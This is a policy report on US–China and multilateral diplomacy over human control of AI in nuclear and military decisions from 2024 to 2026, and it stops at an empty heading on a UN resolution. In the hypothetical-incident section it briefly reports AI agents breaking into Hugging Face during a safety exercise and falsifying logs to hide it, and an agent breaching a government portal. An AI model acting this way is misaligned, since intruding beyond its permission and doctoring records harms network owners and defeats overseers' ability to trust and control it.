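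The stalemate may also have other causes. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal for limits as a trap. He also thought Chinese leaders saw loss of control over AI as abstract, because they were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building the most powerful models. Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva talks for the State Department and later co-wrote the CNAS proposal on military AI, doubts that the Chinese were as ignorant of the risks as they claimed.

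In The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI?*, Mathew Jie Sheng Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong argue that the human control pledge was never an attractive bargaining item for China. Washington had already made the pledge unilaterally, so Beijing would have accepted an American rule and got nothing new in return. They also think the chip restrictions gave Beijing another reason to hold out for concessions.

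The separate AI track let the two governments talk despite their dispute about warheads. The Geneva meeting took place two weeks after China's refusal of a second nuclear meeting became public. But a dispute about technology dominated the AI track instead. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded soon afterwards that a dialogue on AI could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship. The two governments held no second round of AI talks under Biden.

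### The human control commitment

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. They signed no joint document, and each government published its own account. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English text of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words.

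Both governments added that they should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. This wording closely resembles that of China's 2021 position paper. The passage therefore combined a rule Washington had promoted for two years with a principle Beijing had published earlier.

The Lima commitment does not mention AI, although both governments placed it in a paragraph about AI. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the 2022 American, British and French wording also covered actions critical to informing and executing that decision. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still be complying with the commitment. The Los Angeles Times described the two countries as having agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is much broader than what they promised.

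The commitment also has no legal force, no definition of control and no procedure for checking compliance. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but the two countries needed to start somewhere with basic principles.

The commitment was probably easy for China to keep. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and a government that plans to absorb an attack before responding has less need for a machine that could launch within minutes. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang 2025) describes some Chinese experts making this argument. The argument weakens if China moves towards launching on warning, and Zhao, a Chinese arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, reports growing Chinese interest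 in doing so.

### Which channel produced the agreement

When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan how China's position had changed, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," but did not identify the negotiators. In January 2026, he wrote in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* that the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. If so, negotiations had begun by around the time of the Woodside summit, about six months before officials met in Geneva.

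The Lima wording was most likely settled through the channel between Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, though neither government's account of the meeting names the people who settled it. The White House called their regular contacts the "strategic channel", and both governments praised it in Lima. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang had been convinced in private that AI required some cooperation and had authorised the effort. CEPA, a Washington think tank, took Sullivan's briefing as a sign that the two countries had held much deeper talks on the subject than outsiders had guessed.

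Supporters of a separate AI track can point out that both governments presented the commitment as a result of their "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI. Sullivan also wrote that the Geneva meeting had identified critical areas of risk for further work. But China rejected the idea in Geneva, and two months before Lima it declined to endorse similar language at the Seoul summit on military AI. The officials who met in Geneva seem to have raised the subject but been unable to settle it.

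The agreement could also count as nuclear diplomacy. The State Department's arms control bureau had been urging China and Russia to match the American pledge, and one of its officials called it an "extremely important norm" in May 2024. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said in June that China did not want to discuss limits on its arsenal but might discuss other nuclear matters, including AI. Sullivan called the agreement a step on both AI safety and nuclear risk reduction, which he defined as practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished risk reduction from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian policy institute, linked the commitment to concern about Russian nuclear threats.

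This interpretation is right about the commitment's content, but the commitment did not revive the nuclear talks. China did not accept launch notices or the hotline, and it disclosed nothing about its forces. If American officials hoped that AI would lead Beijing back to the nuclear agenda, as Chatham House suggested two years later, that had not happened by the end of Biden's term.

Leader-level diplomacy deserves most of the credit for the pledge. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral forums, and Sullivan explains that a bilateral agreement with Washington would create visible distance between Beijing and Moscow. The head of a foreign ministry department could hardly make that decision. Xi also agreed to the pledge at a meeting where he complained about chip controls and Taiwan, and Biden defended the controls. China had brought up chips when Washington asked for the pledge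 in Geneva, but there is no sign that it received anything on chips in return when it gave the pledge in Lima.

Keeping the tracks separate still helped modestly. If AI had been part of the arms control consultations, China would have had to either reopen a channel it had publicly closed over Taiwan or explain why it was making a nuclear commitment outside that channel. Because the two countries already had talks on AI, their leaders could announce the commitment as one about AI.

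An agreement that depends on leaders is also vulnerable when they leave office. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance the next administration would carry it forward, and he later recalled that Donald Trump's incoming team did not seem particularly interested in the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi returned to the subject of human control of military decisions in November 2026, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that their understanding did not appear in any written statement.

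### How the smaller arsenal shaped the agenda

In early 2024 China had about 500 warheads and the United States about 3,700. Because of this gap, China demands that the largest nuclear powers cut first and refuses to join three-way arms control with the United States and Russia. A proportional cut would preserve the American advantage, and a common ceiling low enough to restrain China would require huge American reductions.

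Secrecy also matters more to the smaller power. *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Brookings essay by a Chinese technical expert, explains that China once relied on "quantitative ambiguity". Its arsenal was so small that it might not have survived an attack, so China kept the number of its weapons secret to leave an attacker unsure of having destroyed them all. As American sensors improved, China added mobile missiles and submarines.

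The American requests differed in how much they would have required China to reveal about its arsenal. A human control pledge reveals nothing, and a launch notice reveals a little, mostly about tests that American satellites can already see. Openness about the size and purpose of the build-up would have revealed the most. China agreed only to the pledge. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because China gives launch notices to Russia but refused them to the United States.

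Chinese ideas of strategic stability help explain the difference. The Brookings essay divides Chinese experts into two schools. The holistic school, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, defines strategic stability as the overall stability of relations between countries, with nuclear weapons as only one factor. The narrow school, which consists mainly of technical experts and some military scholars, such as Lu Yin, limits the term to crisis stability and arms-race stability. The essay comes from the narrow school but concedes that the holistic view has wide influence among academics and foreign policy practitioners.

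The holistic meaning has prevailed among China's top leaders. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, writes that they never accepted the Western definition. They think a stable relationship requires Washington to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and respect its core interests, and they want this settled before they take on nuclear issues. On this view, US arms sales to Taiwan were already part of the subject of the nuclear talks when Beijing suspended the talks over them. The American complaint of "linkage" and the Chinese phrase "necessary conditions" may describe the same decision.

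The definitions also affect who is worth talking to. The Chinese experts who attend nuclear dialogues often share the American vocabulary, but Zhao reports that Xi's consolidation of power has marginalized them. Many of them did not foresee the rapid construction of missile silos and still do not understand its military purpose. An agreement among specialists on how AI affects second-strike capability might therefore have little influence on Chinese policy.

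Chinese participants also have complaints. In the 1990s they showed American scientists around a nuclear weapons laboratory and a test site, and according to the Brookings essay, Washington then went back on its offer of a return visit to Nevada. A congressional report that accused China of stealing warhead designs ended an exchange between the two countries' laboratories. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration asked for strategic stability to be taken off the agenda of a long-running conference in California, but twenty years later the Americans were asking to discuss it.

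### The dispute over mutual vulnerability

China wants the United States to say that it accepts mutual vulnerability, but no American administration has done so. Some American experts regard Chinese retaliation as unavoidable, while others want to keep reducing the damage China could do, through missile defence and the ability to destroy Chinese missiles before launch.

*Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* (Perkovich 2022) collects the main objections to a declaration. Matthew Costlow, an American analyst, argues that Beijing would take it to mean that Washington was ready to sacrifice any interest that conflicted with China's. This would encourage Chinese territorial claims and frighten American allies. Masashi Murano, a Japanese specialist, expects that China would feel freer to use conventional force. This worry rests on the stability–instability paradox, the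 idea that two countries may take more risks below the nuclear level if they are sure neither will start a nuclear war.

Perkovich replies that Chinese officials already believe the United States seeks military superiority and a change of regime in Beijing, and that a polite declaration would not persuade them otherwise. Murano himself expects China to become more assertive whatever Washington says about vulnerability. Perkovich then gives four reasons in favour of the declaration:

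- China has the means to build a force that could overwhelm any defence, and a policy that ignores this invites reckless risks and wasted money.
- Without clarity on the point, the two countries have little hope of limiting an arms race.
- If allies stopped hoping for an escape from vulnerability, they would put more effort into conventional defences and diplomacy.
- An American declaration would put the burden on Beijing. If China still refused to talk, Washington would find it easier to rally other countries.

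He would make the declaration without asking for anything in return, because he doubts China would make a concession in exchange for an admission of something it considers obvious.

His answer to Murano is convincing on China's opinion of American intentions, but it does less to ease the allies' fears. Perkovich also recognises a deeper difficulty. He defines mutual vulnerability as a condition in which each side can inflict damage greater than the value of what they are fighting over. If China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, the same expected damage may deter Washington sooner than Beijing, which is what opponents of a declaration fear.

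The dispute has sharpened as China's arsenal has grown. Liu Chong, a researcher at a state-linked institute in Beijing, described a Track 2 meeting held in Shanghai in March 2024 (translated in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*). According to Liu, American scholars had earlier told their Chinese counterparts that Washington could live with vulnerability but would not say so openly. At this meeting, a well-known American scholar said the United States could accept "vulnerability", meaning retaliation with a few warheads, but not an "existential threat" from dozens or hundreds.

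Rough arithmetic shows why this alarmed the Chinese side. If "a few" means five and a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of China's warheads, only five would survive if China had 50 in total, a tenth of what it had that year. Missile defences might stop those five. Liu asks why Washington would object to a larger Chinese force unless it wanted to keep the option of a first strike or nuclear blackmail. He thinks a larger arsenal would make an American attack less tempting without making a Chinese one more likely.

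He has a good point about crisis stability, since the United States would still have far more warheads than China could destroy. But a build-up can improve crisis stability and still start an arms race, especially when Washington is also trying to deter Russia. Zhao also doubts that fear of American technology explains the build-up. China did not expand its forces much after Reagan announced SDI in 1983 or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and fixed silos are not the cheapest answer to missile defence. Zhao thinks Xi wants a larger arsenal mainly to make the United States treat China as a power it must coexist with. If he is right, a declaration of mutual vulnerability might please Beijing without slowing silo construction.

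The human control commitment avoided this dispute, which is partly why Biden and Xi could agree to it. Other uses of AI raise it again. The Brookings essay names American efforts to detect Chinese submarines and to watch mobile missiles from space as threats to China's ability to retaliate, and AI would make both more effective. American officials in a separate AI channel could not offer to limit such tracking unless their government had first decided it did not want to be able to find the missiles. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two countries to resume strategic stability talks and discuss human control there. He wants them to compare what each means by it and consider a promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems.

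## US–China talks in 2025 and 2026: the Super Intelligence Dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Like the Geneva meeting of 2024, the dialogue is separate from any talks on nuclear weapons. But trade negotiators run it, and neither government has said clearly whether it covers military AI.

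### How AI returned to the agenda

In 2025 the two governments mostly argued about tariffs, chips and rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. In October Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and pledged to avoid steps that the other side would see as a major escalation.

AI came up again in spring 2026, when the American company Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a limited group of users. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says the release turned vague talk about AI governance into a discussion of cyber vulnerabilities. Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. Then they worried that American firms would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. Lee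 thinks this gave Beijing an incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

This incentive may explain why China was willing to discuss an AI alert channel after leaving the American proposal for a crisis hotline unanswered in 2024. An AI alert mainly helps the country with the more exposed networks, and China could receive one without disclosing anything about its warheads.

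When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the leaders made only slight progress on AI, and even less on nuclear weapons. Trump told reporters that he had presented a "denuclearization" proposal and received "a very positive response". But Davenport (2026) notes in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

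On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were not discussed and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. By the next day, Bessent had told CNBC that both sides had agreed to a hotline, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

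Xi visited the White House that week. Late on 25 September, the White House announced the dialogue, a further exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

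The White House also set limits on the talks. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What each government said

The two governments described all three of their 2026 summits differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts of the May meeting, and War on the Rocks compares those of the September meeting. For November, the US account comes from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the Chinese account comes from the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In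 Military Situations* (2026).

| Summit | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability", based on "fairness and reciprocity" | The same phrase, which Wang Yi linked to competition within "proper limits" and respect for "core interests" |
| Washington, September | The two countries "established" a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" | They "can continue their dialogue on AI", and AI "must be kept under human control" |
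| Shenzhen, November | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent) | The two should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Xi to Trump) |

In September the United States presented the dialogue as new, while China described it as a continuation of an existing one. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese accounts kept saying AI. The change of vocabulary matters little in itself, but if the two governments cannot describe a one-word agreement in the same way, they are likely to have trouble agreeing on terms such as "incident" and "human control".

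The Chinese sentence on human control covers all AI, civilian and military, so it is broader than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because it does not specify any decision that a human must make.

Bessent said on 10 November that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing AI models. He still described the alert channel as something they had agreed to establish, and neither government has announced that it is working.

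Trump and Xi met for a little over an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", and the White House had not yet published its own account. Bessent described the agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day, but VOA noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement.

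The two leaders discussed AI before the end of November, so the promised exchange took place, but only in a loose sense. Reports on the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue with its own delegates or agenda. If there was one, the two governments did not publicize it.

Bessent described the agreement inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that SI makes, then that SI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the first version, a drone could not choose a single truck to attack without a person taking part. Under the last, a commander could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. None of the versions covers warning systems or the advice a leader receives before deciding. The Chinese account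 does not mention military decisions, so there is no public evidence that Beijing accepted any of these wordings.

### The two meanings of strategic stability

In May, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Rust (2026), in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, explains that Xi meant a relationship of cooperation, benign competition, manageable differences and peace. This is more abstract than the meaning an arms control specialist would expect, which is that neither country could gain by striking first. China Policy's *Constructive strategic stability explained* summarises a broader reading by Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai. He says the new concept covers politics, economics, technology and global governance, and requires the two countries to keep trade relations and technological cooperation from breaking down.

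American AI that could find China's mobile missiles would weaken strategic stability in the nuclear sense, even if relations remained friendly. An arms sale to Taiwan would hardly affect how many Chinese missiles could survive an attack, but Beijing would regard it as a serious breach of stability in the political sense. According to Liu, Xi said at the May summit that Taiwan was the most important issue in the relationship, while the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

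Analysts disagree about whether the phrase will help. Nye (2026), in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, calls it a downgrade from earlier Chinese labels for the relationship, such as the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997, and finds that it is the first not to center on partnership and cooperation. He thinks it lets Beijing present any future tariff, export control or arms sale as a U.S. breach of the agreement.

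Rust is more hopeful. Chinese leaders had long rejected the idea that the two countries were competing, and Xi now accepts managed competition. Rust also cites Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who says the United States had never before accepted a Chinese concept for the whole relationship. Since Beijing wants agreement on the relationship before it discusses specific problems, the phrase could clear the way for nuclear risk reduction. Rust adds that this would require American concessions, above all acceptance of mutual vulnerability. Rust also says Chinese experts doubt that Washington cares about nuclear stability now that it has announced Golden Dome, a missile defence system meant to work against Russia and China as well as smaller powers.

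Both may be right, because China can use the phrase to justify either opening talks or leaving them. China suspended the nuclear consultations in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, before the two governments had agreed on any such phrase, so the phrase gives Beijing a better argument for something it was already willing to do. In May, Trump was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth $12–14 billion, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". The AI dialogue therefore began during a calm that depended partly on his decision about the package.

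### Who leads the talks and what they cover

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. His counterpart, He Lifeng, leads China's trade negotiations. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said that the two had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, and that the governments would also discuss the next steps there. AI is therefore now part of the same talks as tariffs and investment, rather than talks on nuclear weapons.

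Having Vice Premier He and Bessent discuss AI has some advantages. He is more senior than the foreign ministry department head who led the Chinese side in Geneva. The two meet often, so AI does not need a special meeting. They can exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another, and Chinese officials can complain about chips under another agenda item. That may be why chips did not dominate the AI discussion in September as they had in Geneva.

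The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to every trade dispute. On 16 November, three days before the summit that was supposed to advance Bessent's AI dialogue, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to Mint, Bessent's own Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but China did not cancel the meeting, and it listed AI cooperation among the results. This is modest evidence that the dialogue can survive a dispute over chips. A harder test may come when the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

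The other disadvantage is that the negotiators have no authority over the most dangerous uses of AI. The Treasury does not run American military networks, and He does not run Chinese ones. China's Foreign Ministry handles military AI as part of arms control, but neither government has said that its arms control officials take part in the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

The dialogue's clearest subject is AI that acts without permission. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, Bessent said before the Washington summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and cyberattacks by groups outside government. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, which could include military accidents, but this is not stated in any published text.

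Military-to-military talks might cover some of the remaining issues. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported in September that such talks were continuing, and Rust notes that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants more of them. Officers who already discuss encounters between ships and aircraft could add uncrewed vessels fairly easily. There is no public sign that they have discussed AI in nuclear warning systems or AI that tracks missiles. The 2024 commitment still covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and no US–China channel is responsible for expanding it.

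Erica Lonergan, a political scientist, writes in War on the Rocks that in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. An official deciding whether to use the incident channel in such a case might see nothing to report, because no AI agent has escaped, nobody has entered a foreign network, and the mistake happened inside one government's own intelligence work.

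### Proposals for the talks

In September 2026, the Brookings Institution published a proposal for the Super Intelligence Dialogue, *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese co-author, Jiang. The paper came out of a Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Its recommendations are nuclear red lines, a shared definition of human control, and a hotline for military AI.

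The definition may be the most useful of the three, since Bessent's remarks show how much the term can hide. If an officer has one minute to approve 200 targets chosen by AI, that leaves 0.3 seconds for each. A human is involved, but few people would say the human is in control. Delegates could settle cases like this without disclosing where any weapon is.

Some red lines would be easier to agree on than others. Each government could easily promise not to let AI launch its nuclear weapons. A promise to keep AI tools out of the other side's nuclear command networks, or not to use AI to track missiles, would be more useful but much harder to get. Treasury officials could not negotiate any of these promises without people from the defence and foreign ministries.

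In July, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed something more modest, a technical exchange. The governments have since announced something close to this, and Bessent expects them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". Specialists can do this without first agreeing on what strategic stability means, and they would develop some shared vocabulary. But commercial testing methods are of little use for assessing a classified warning system. Washington will also limit what it shares, since a good test of how well a model finds security flaws can help a rival build a model that finds more of them.

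Lonergan, writing in November, treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures and thinks they should be judged by whether they make accidental war less likely. She thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI or include any means of verification. She notes that Washington used the hotline with Moscow during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Shared expectations can also provide early warning, because a government notices when its rival stops behaving as agreed. She acknowledges that such measures are easy to abandon, and that negotiating them can become an end in itself.

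Her argument is sound, but the Cold War examples depend on both sides wanting to use the line in a crisis. Rust reports that Beijing prefers preventing crises to managing them, while Washington complains that China drops crisis channels to protest about other issues and wants guardrails "siloed" from the rest of the relationship. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Calls on a new military AI hotline could also go unanswered. The Super Intelligence channel would be more dependable if duty staff could send routine notices on their own authority, as they do at the nuclear risk reduction centres.

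Some experts expect little from any design. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country wants limits now. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is for each government to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. He may be right about the next meeting, but a government can spend years explaining its view of the risks without deciding who should answer a call about an AI incident.

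### An AI agent in a nuclear command network

Suppose an American security company releases an autonomous agent to trace a criminal gang that has locked the company's clients' files. Without anyone at the company intending it, the agent follows stolen passwords into a Chinese telecom network and then into a military network that carries both ordinary traffic and data from China's missile warning system.

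The first steps are realistic. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

Chinese operators would see an intruder in a system that China relies on to detect a nuclear attack. They could not easily tell an accident from spying, or from an attempt to blind the system before a strike. The two countries would have several ways to talk, none of them designed for this case:

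| Channel | Who would speak | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence incident channel | Probably the staffs of Bessent and He, since neither government has named an operator | No agreed threshold, and neither staff controls military networks |
| Defence Telephone Link, agreed in 2008 | The Pentagon and China's defence ministry | Beijing may refuse the call or take it as an admission of a military operation |
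| The White House and Wang Yi | Senior foreign policy officials | They can reach both presidents, but only if they know about the incident |
| Direct call | Trump and Xi | Both staffs must first agree that the matter is urgent |

Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The last two channels could carry that news, but someone would first have to recognise that the network was part of nuclear command. The company probably would not know, and the Treasury might not either. If the agent had strayed into a Russian network instead, an American official could have used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have handled questions about cyber incidents since 2013. Washington has no such centre-to-centre line with Beijing.

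Most of the delay in telling China about an AI incident would happen inside the United States. Suppose an AI company takes three hours to notice a problem and five to decide to report it, federal agencies take four to confirm the facts, and an official takes one to reach Beijing. These numbers are invented, but in this example China would hear after 13 hours, and an instant connection to Beijing would save only one. A law requiring the company to report within an hour of noticing the problem would save four. This supports the view of Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, that both governments first need systems that oblige their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then a threshold for telling the other country.

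The contents of a warning could also give away secrets. If Washington said that an agent had entered China's nuclear command network, it would reveal that it could identify that network. If Beijing called to complain, it would confirm the location. The Americans could avoid both problems by sending only the network addresses, the time of entry and instructions for removing the agent, without asking what the network was for. Chinese engineers could check this information without having to trust the sender. An attacker would be unlikely to send it, because removing the agent would end the attack.

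Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. This one falls between them, because the company launched the agent on purpose but did not choose where it went. If the agent had belonged to an American intelligence agency, the United States would probably have sent no notice, since governments do not normally announce their spying.

A channel could therefore make silence more alarming. Suppose Chinese officers think an intrusion is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and expect Washington to report 80 per cent of accidents within a day and no deliberate operations. If a day passes without a message, they should lower their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. If they expected Washington to report only 20 per cent of accidents, the same silence would lower it only to about 44 per cent. The danger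 is greatest when Beijing trusts the channel but the American reporting system is too slow for Washington to use it in time.

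## Three-power and five-power talks: the P5 process and the Shenzhen summit

Russia has the world's largest nuclear stockpile but takes no part in the US–China talks on AI. Since 2022, governments have raised the use of AI in nuclear command in several larger forums that include Russia: the group of five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty's review conference, the UN General Assembly, and a summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents in November 2026. The United States, China and Russia have not accepted a common text in any of them.

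### The five recognised nuclear powers

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, or P5. Since 2009 their diplomats have met in the P5 process to discuss nuclear doctrine, risk reduction and their duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group works by consensus and has never negotiated limits on weapons.

In January 2022 the five governments jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, according to Arms Control Today. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Later that year, France, Britain and the United States made their pledge on human control without Russia and China, in a working paper for the treaty's 2022 review conference. Each was describing its own policy, so they did not need the other two to agree. Because the pledge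 extends to actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, it could in principle cover the warning data and advice that reach a leader.

Sullivan proposed a wider agreement in a June 2023 speech to the Arms Control Association, Deccan Herald reported. He said Washington would try to revive arms control talks among the five, starting with advance notice of missile tests. Such a pact could lead to others on crisis communication and AI, including a rule requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons".

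Test notices were a sensible place to start because Russia already had notification agreements with both the United States and China, and only an agreement between the United States and China was missing. A five-power arrangement would have let China fill that gap without appearing to concede something to the United States alone.

The five never reached such an agreement. Russia was refusing arms control talks because of Ukraine. China did not answer the American proposal on launch notices, and it accepted human control only in the narrower sentence it agreed bilaterally with Biden in November 2024. Russia opposed similar language in multilateral forums.

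By the end of 2024, four of the five powers had therefore accepted some version of the pledge, so a five-power statement would mainly have added Russia's signature. It would probably have had to use the narrower Chinese wording, which would have committed Washington, London and Paris to less than they had already promised.

Russia may have had a military reason to hold back. Deccan Herald notes that some countries see AI as a possible deterrent because computers could carry out a counterattack after a first strike had killed the leadership. It mentions Putin's boasts about the Poseidon torpedo in this context. But a leader who authorised retaliation in advance could argue that a human had made the decision. A government could therefore keep such a system and still sign a loosely worded pledge, so this reason better explains Russian caution about a detailed text than opposition to any text.

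The five have said little in public about AI since then. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that the nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice.

Experts from the five countries have discussed more. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes a project that the European Leadership Network, a non-governmental group of present and former European leaders, ran with US State Department funding. The network commissioned surveys of the literature in China, France, Russia and Britain, and held confidential workshops with participants from all five countries. In two exercises, participants explored how a crisis might escalate or calm down if one side believed its adversary had put AI into NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools.

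Saltini found that all five states stress human oversight of nuclear decisions, although it was unclear how far their interpretations overlapped. All five also see value in AI for detecting threats early, following a situation as it develops and supporting decisions. These uses shape what a leader believes is happening. The five could agree on who makes the final decision and still disagree about how much of the evidence may come from a machine.

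Saltini recommended that the five quickly agree to a moratorium on high-risk models in NC3, with a scoring system to decide which models count. It would mainly target large language models, because they are opaque and unreliable. The moratorium would restrain governments more than a pledge about the final decision would, but it would be harder to trust, because each government would score its own models and the others could not inspect the secret systems that contained them.

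### The 2026 review conference

Countries without nuclear weapons have more influence at the treaty's review conferences, which adopt their final documents by consensus. But that rule also gives each nuclear power a veto. Kimball (2025) reported in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* that the last preparatory meeting, in May 2025, nearly agreed on ways to strengthen the review process, but disputes among nuclear-weapon states prevented an agreement.

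The conference met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft very early. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy credits this early draft with bringing the parties remarkably close to agreement. According to South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*, the draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to entanglement, the danger that a conventional attack will hit nuclear forces because conventional and nuclear forces share bases or networks.

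The final draft dropped both passages and said only that discussions of the risks of emerging technologies should continue. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the earlier drafts' language on AI in nuclear command.

Along with AI, the text lost its paragraph on nuclear sharing (the basing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries), its references to North Korea's weapons programmes, and its safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russia occupies. Observers from Reaching Critical Will complained that the remaining document "conveys the sense that it was written by the nuclear-armed States".

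The conference then failed over Iran. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran's nuclear programme, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet chose not to force a public confrontation over the document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the review process.

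This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and none of the three disputes was about technology. Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to Zaporizhzhia, and the United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposal for another conference.

Rand worried in 2024 that AI would distract the treaty's members from more pressing business. The 2026 conference gives that worry little support, because the delegates dropped AI and still failed to reach agreement. It better supports her preference for a separate forum. Even if Russia had accepted the sentence on human control, the sentence would have been lost when the parties could not agree about Iran. A document on AI alone would have needed Russia's consent but not a settlement of the Iranian dispute.

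### General Assembly resolution 80/23

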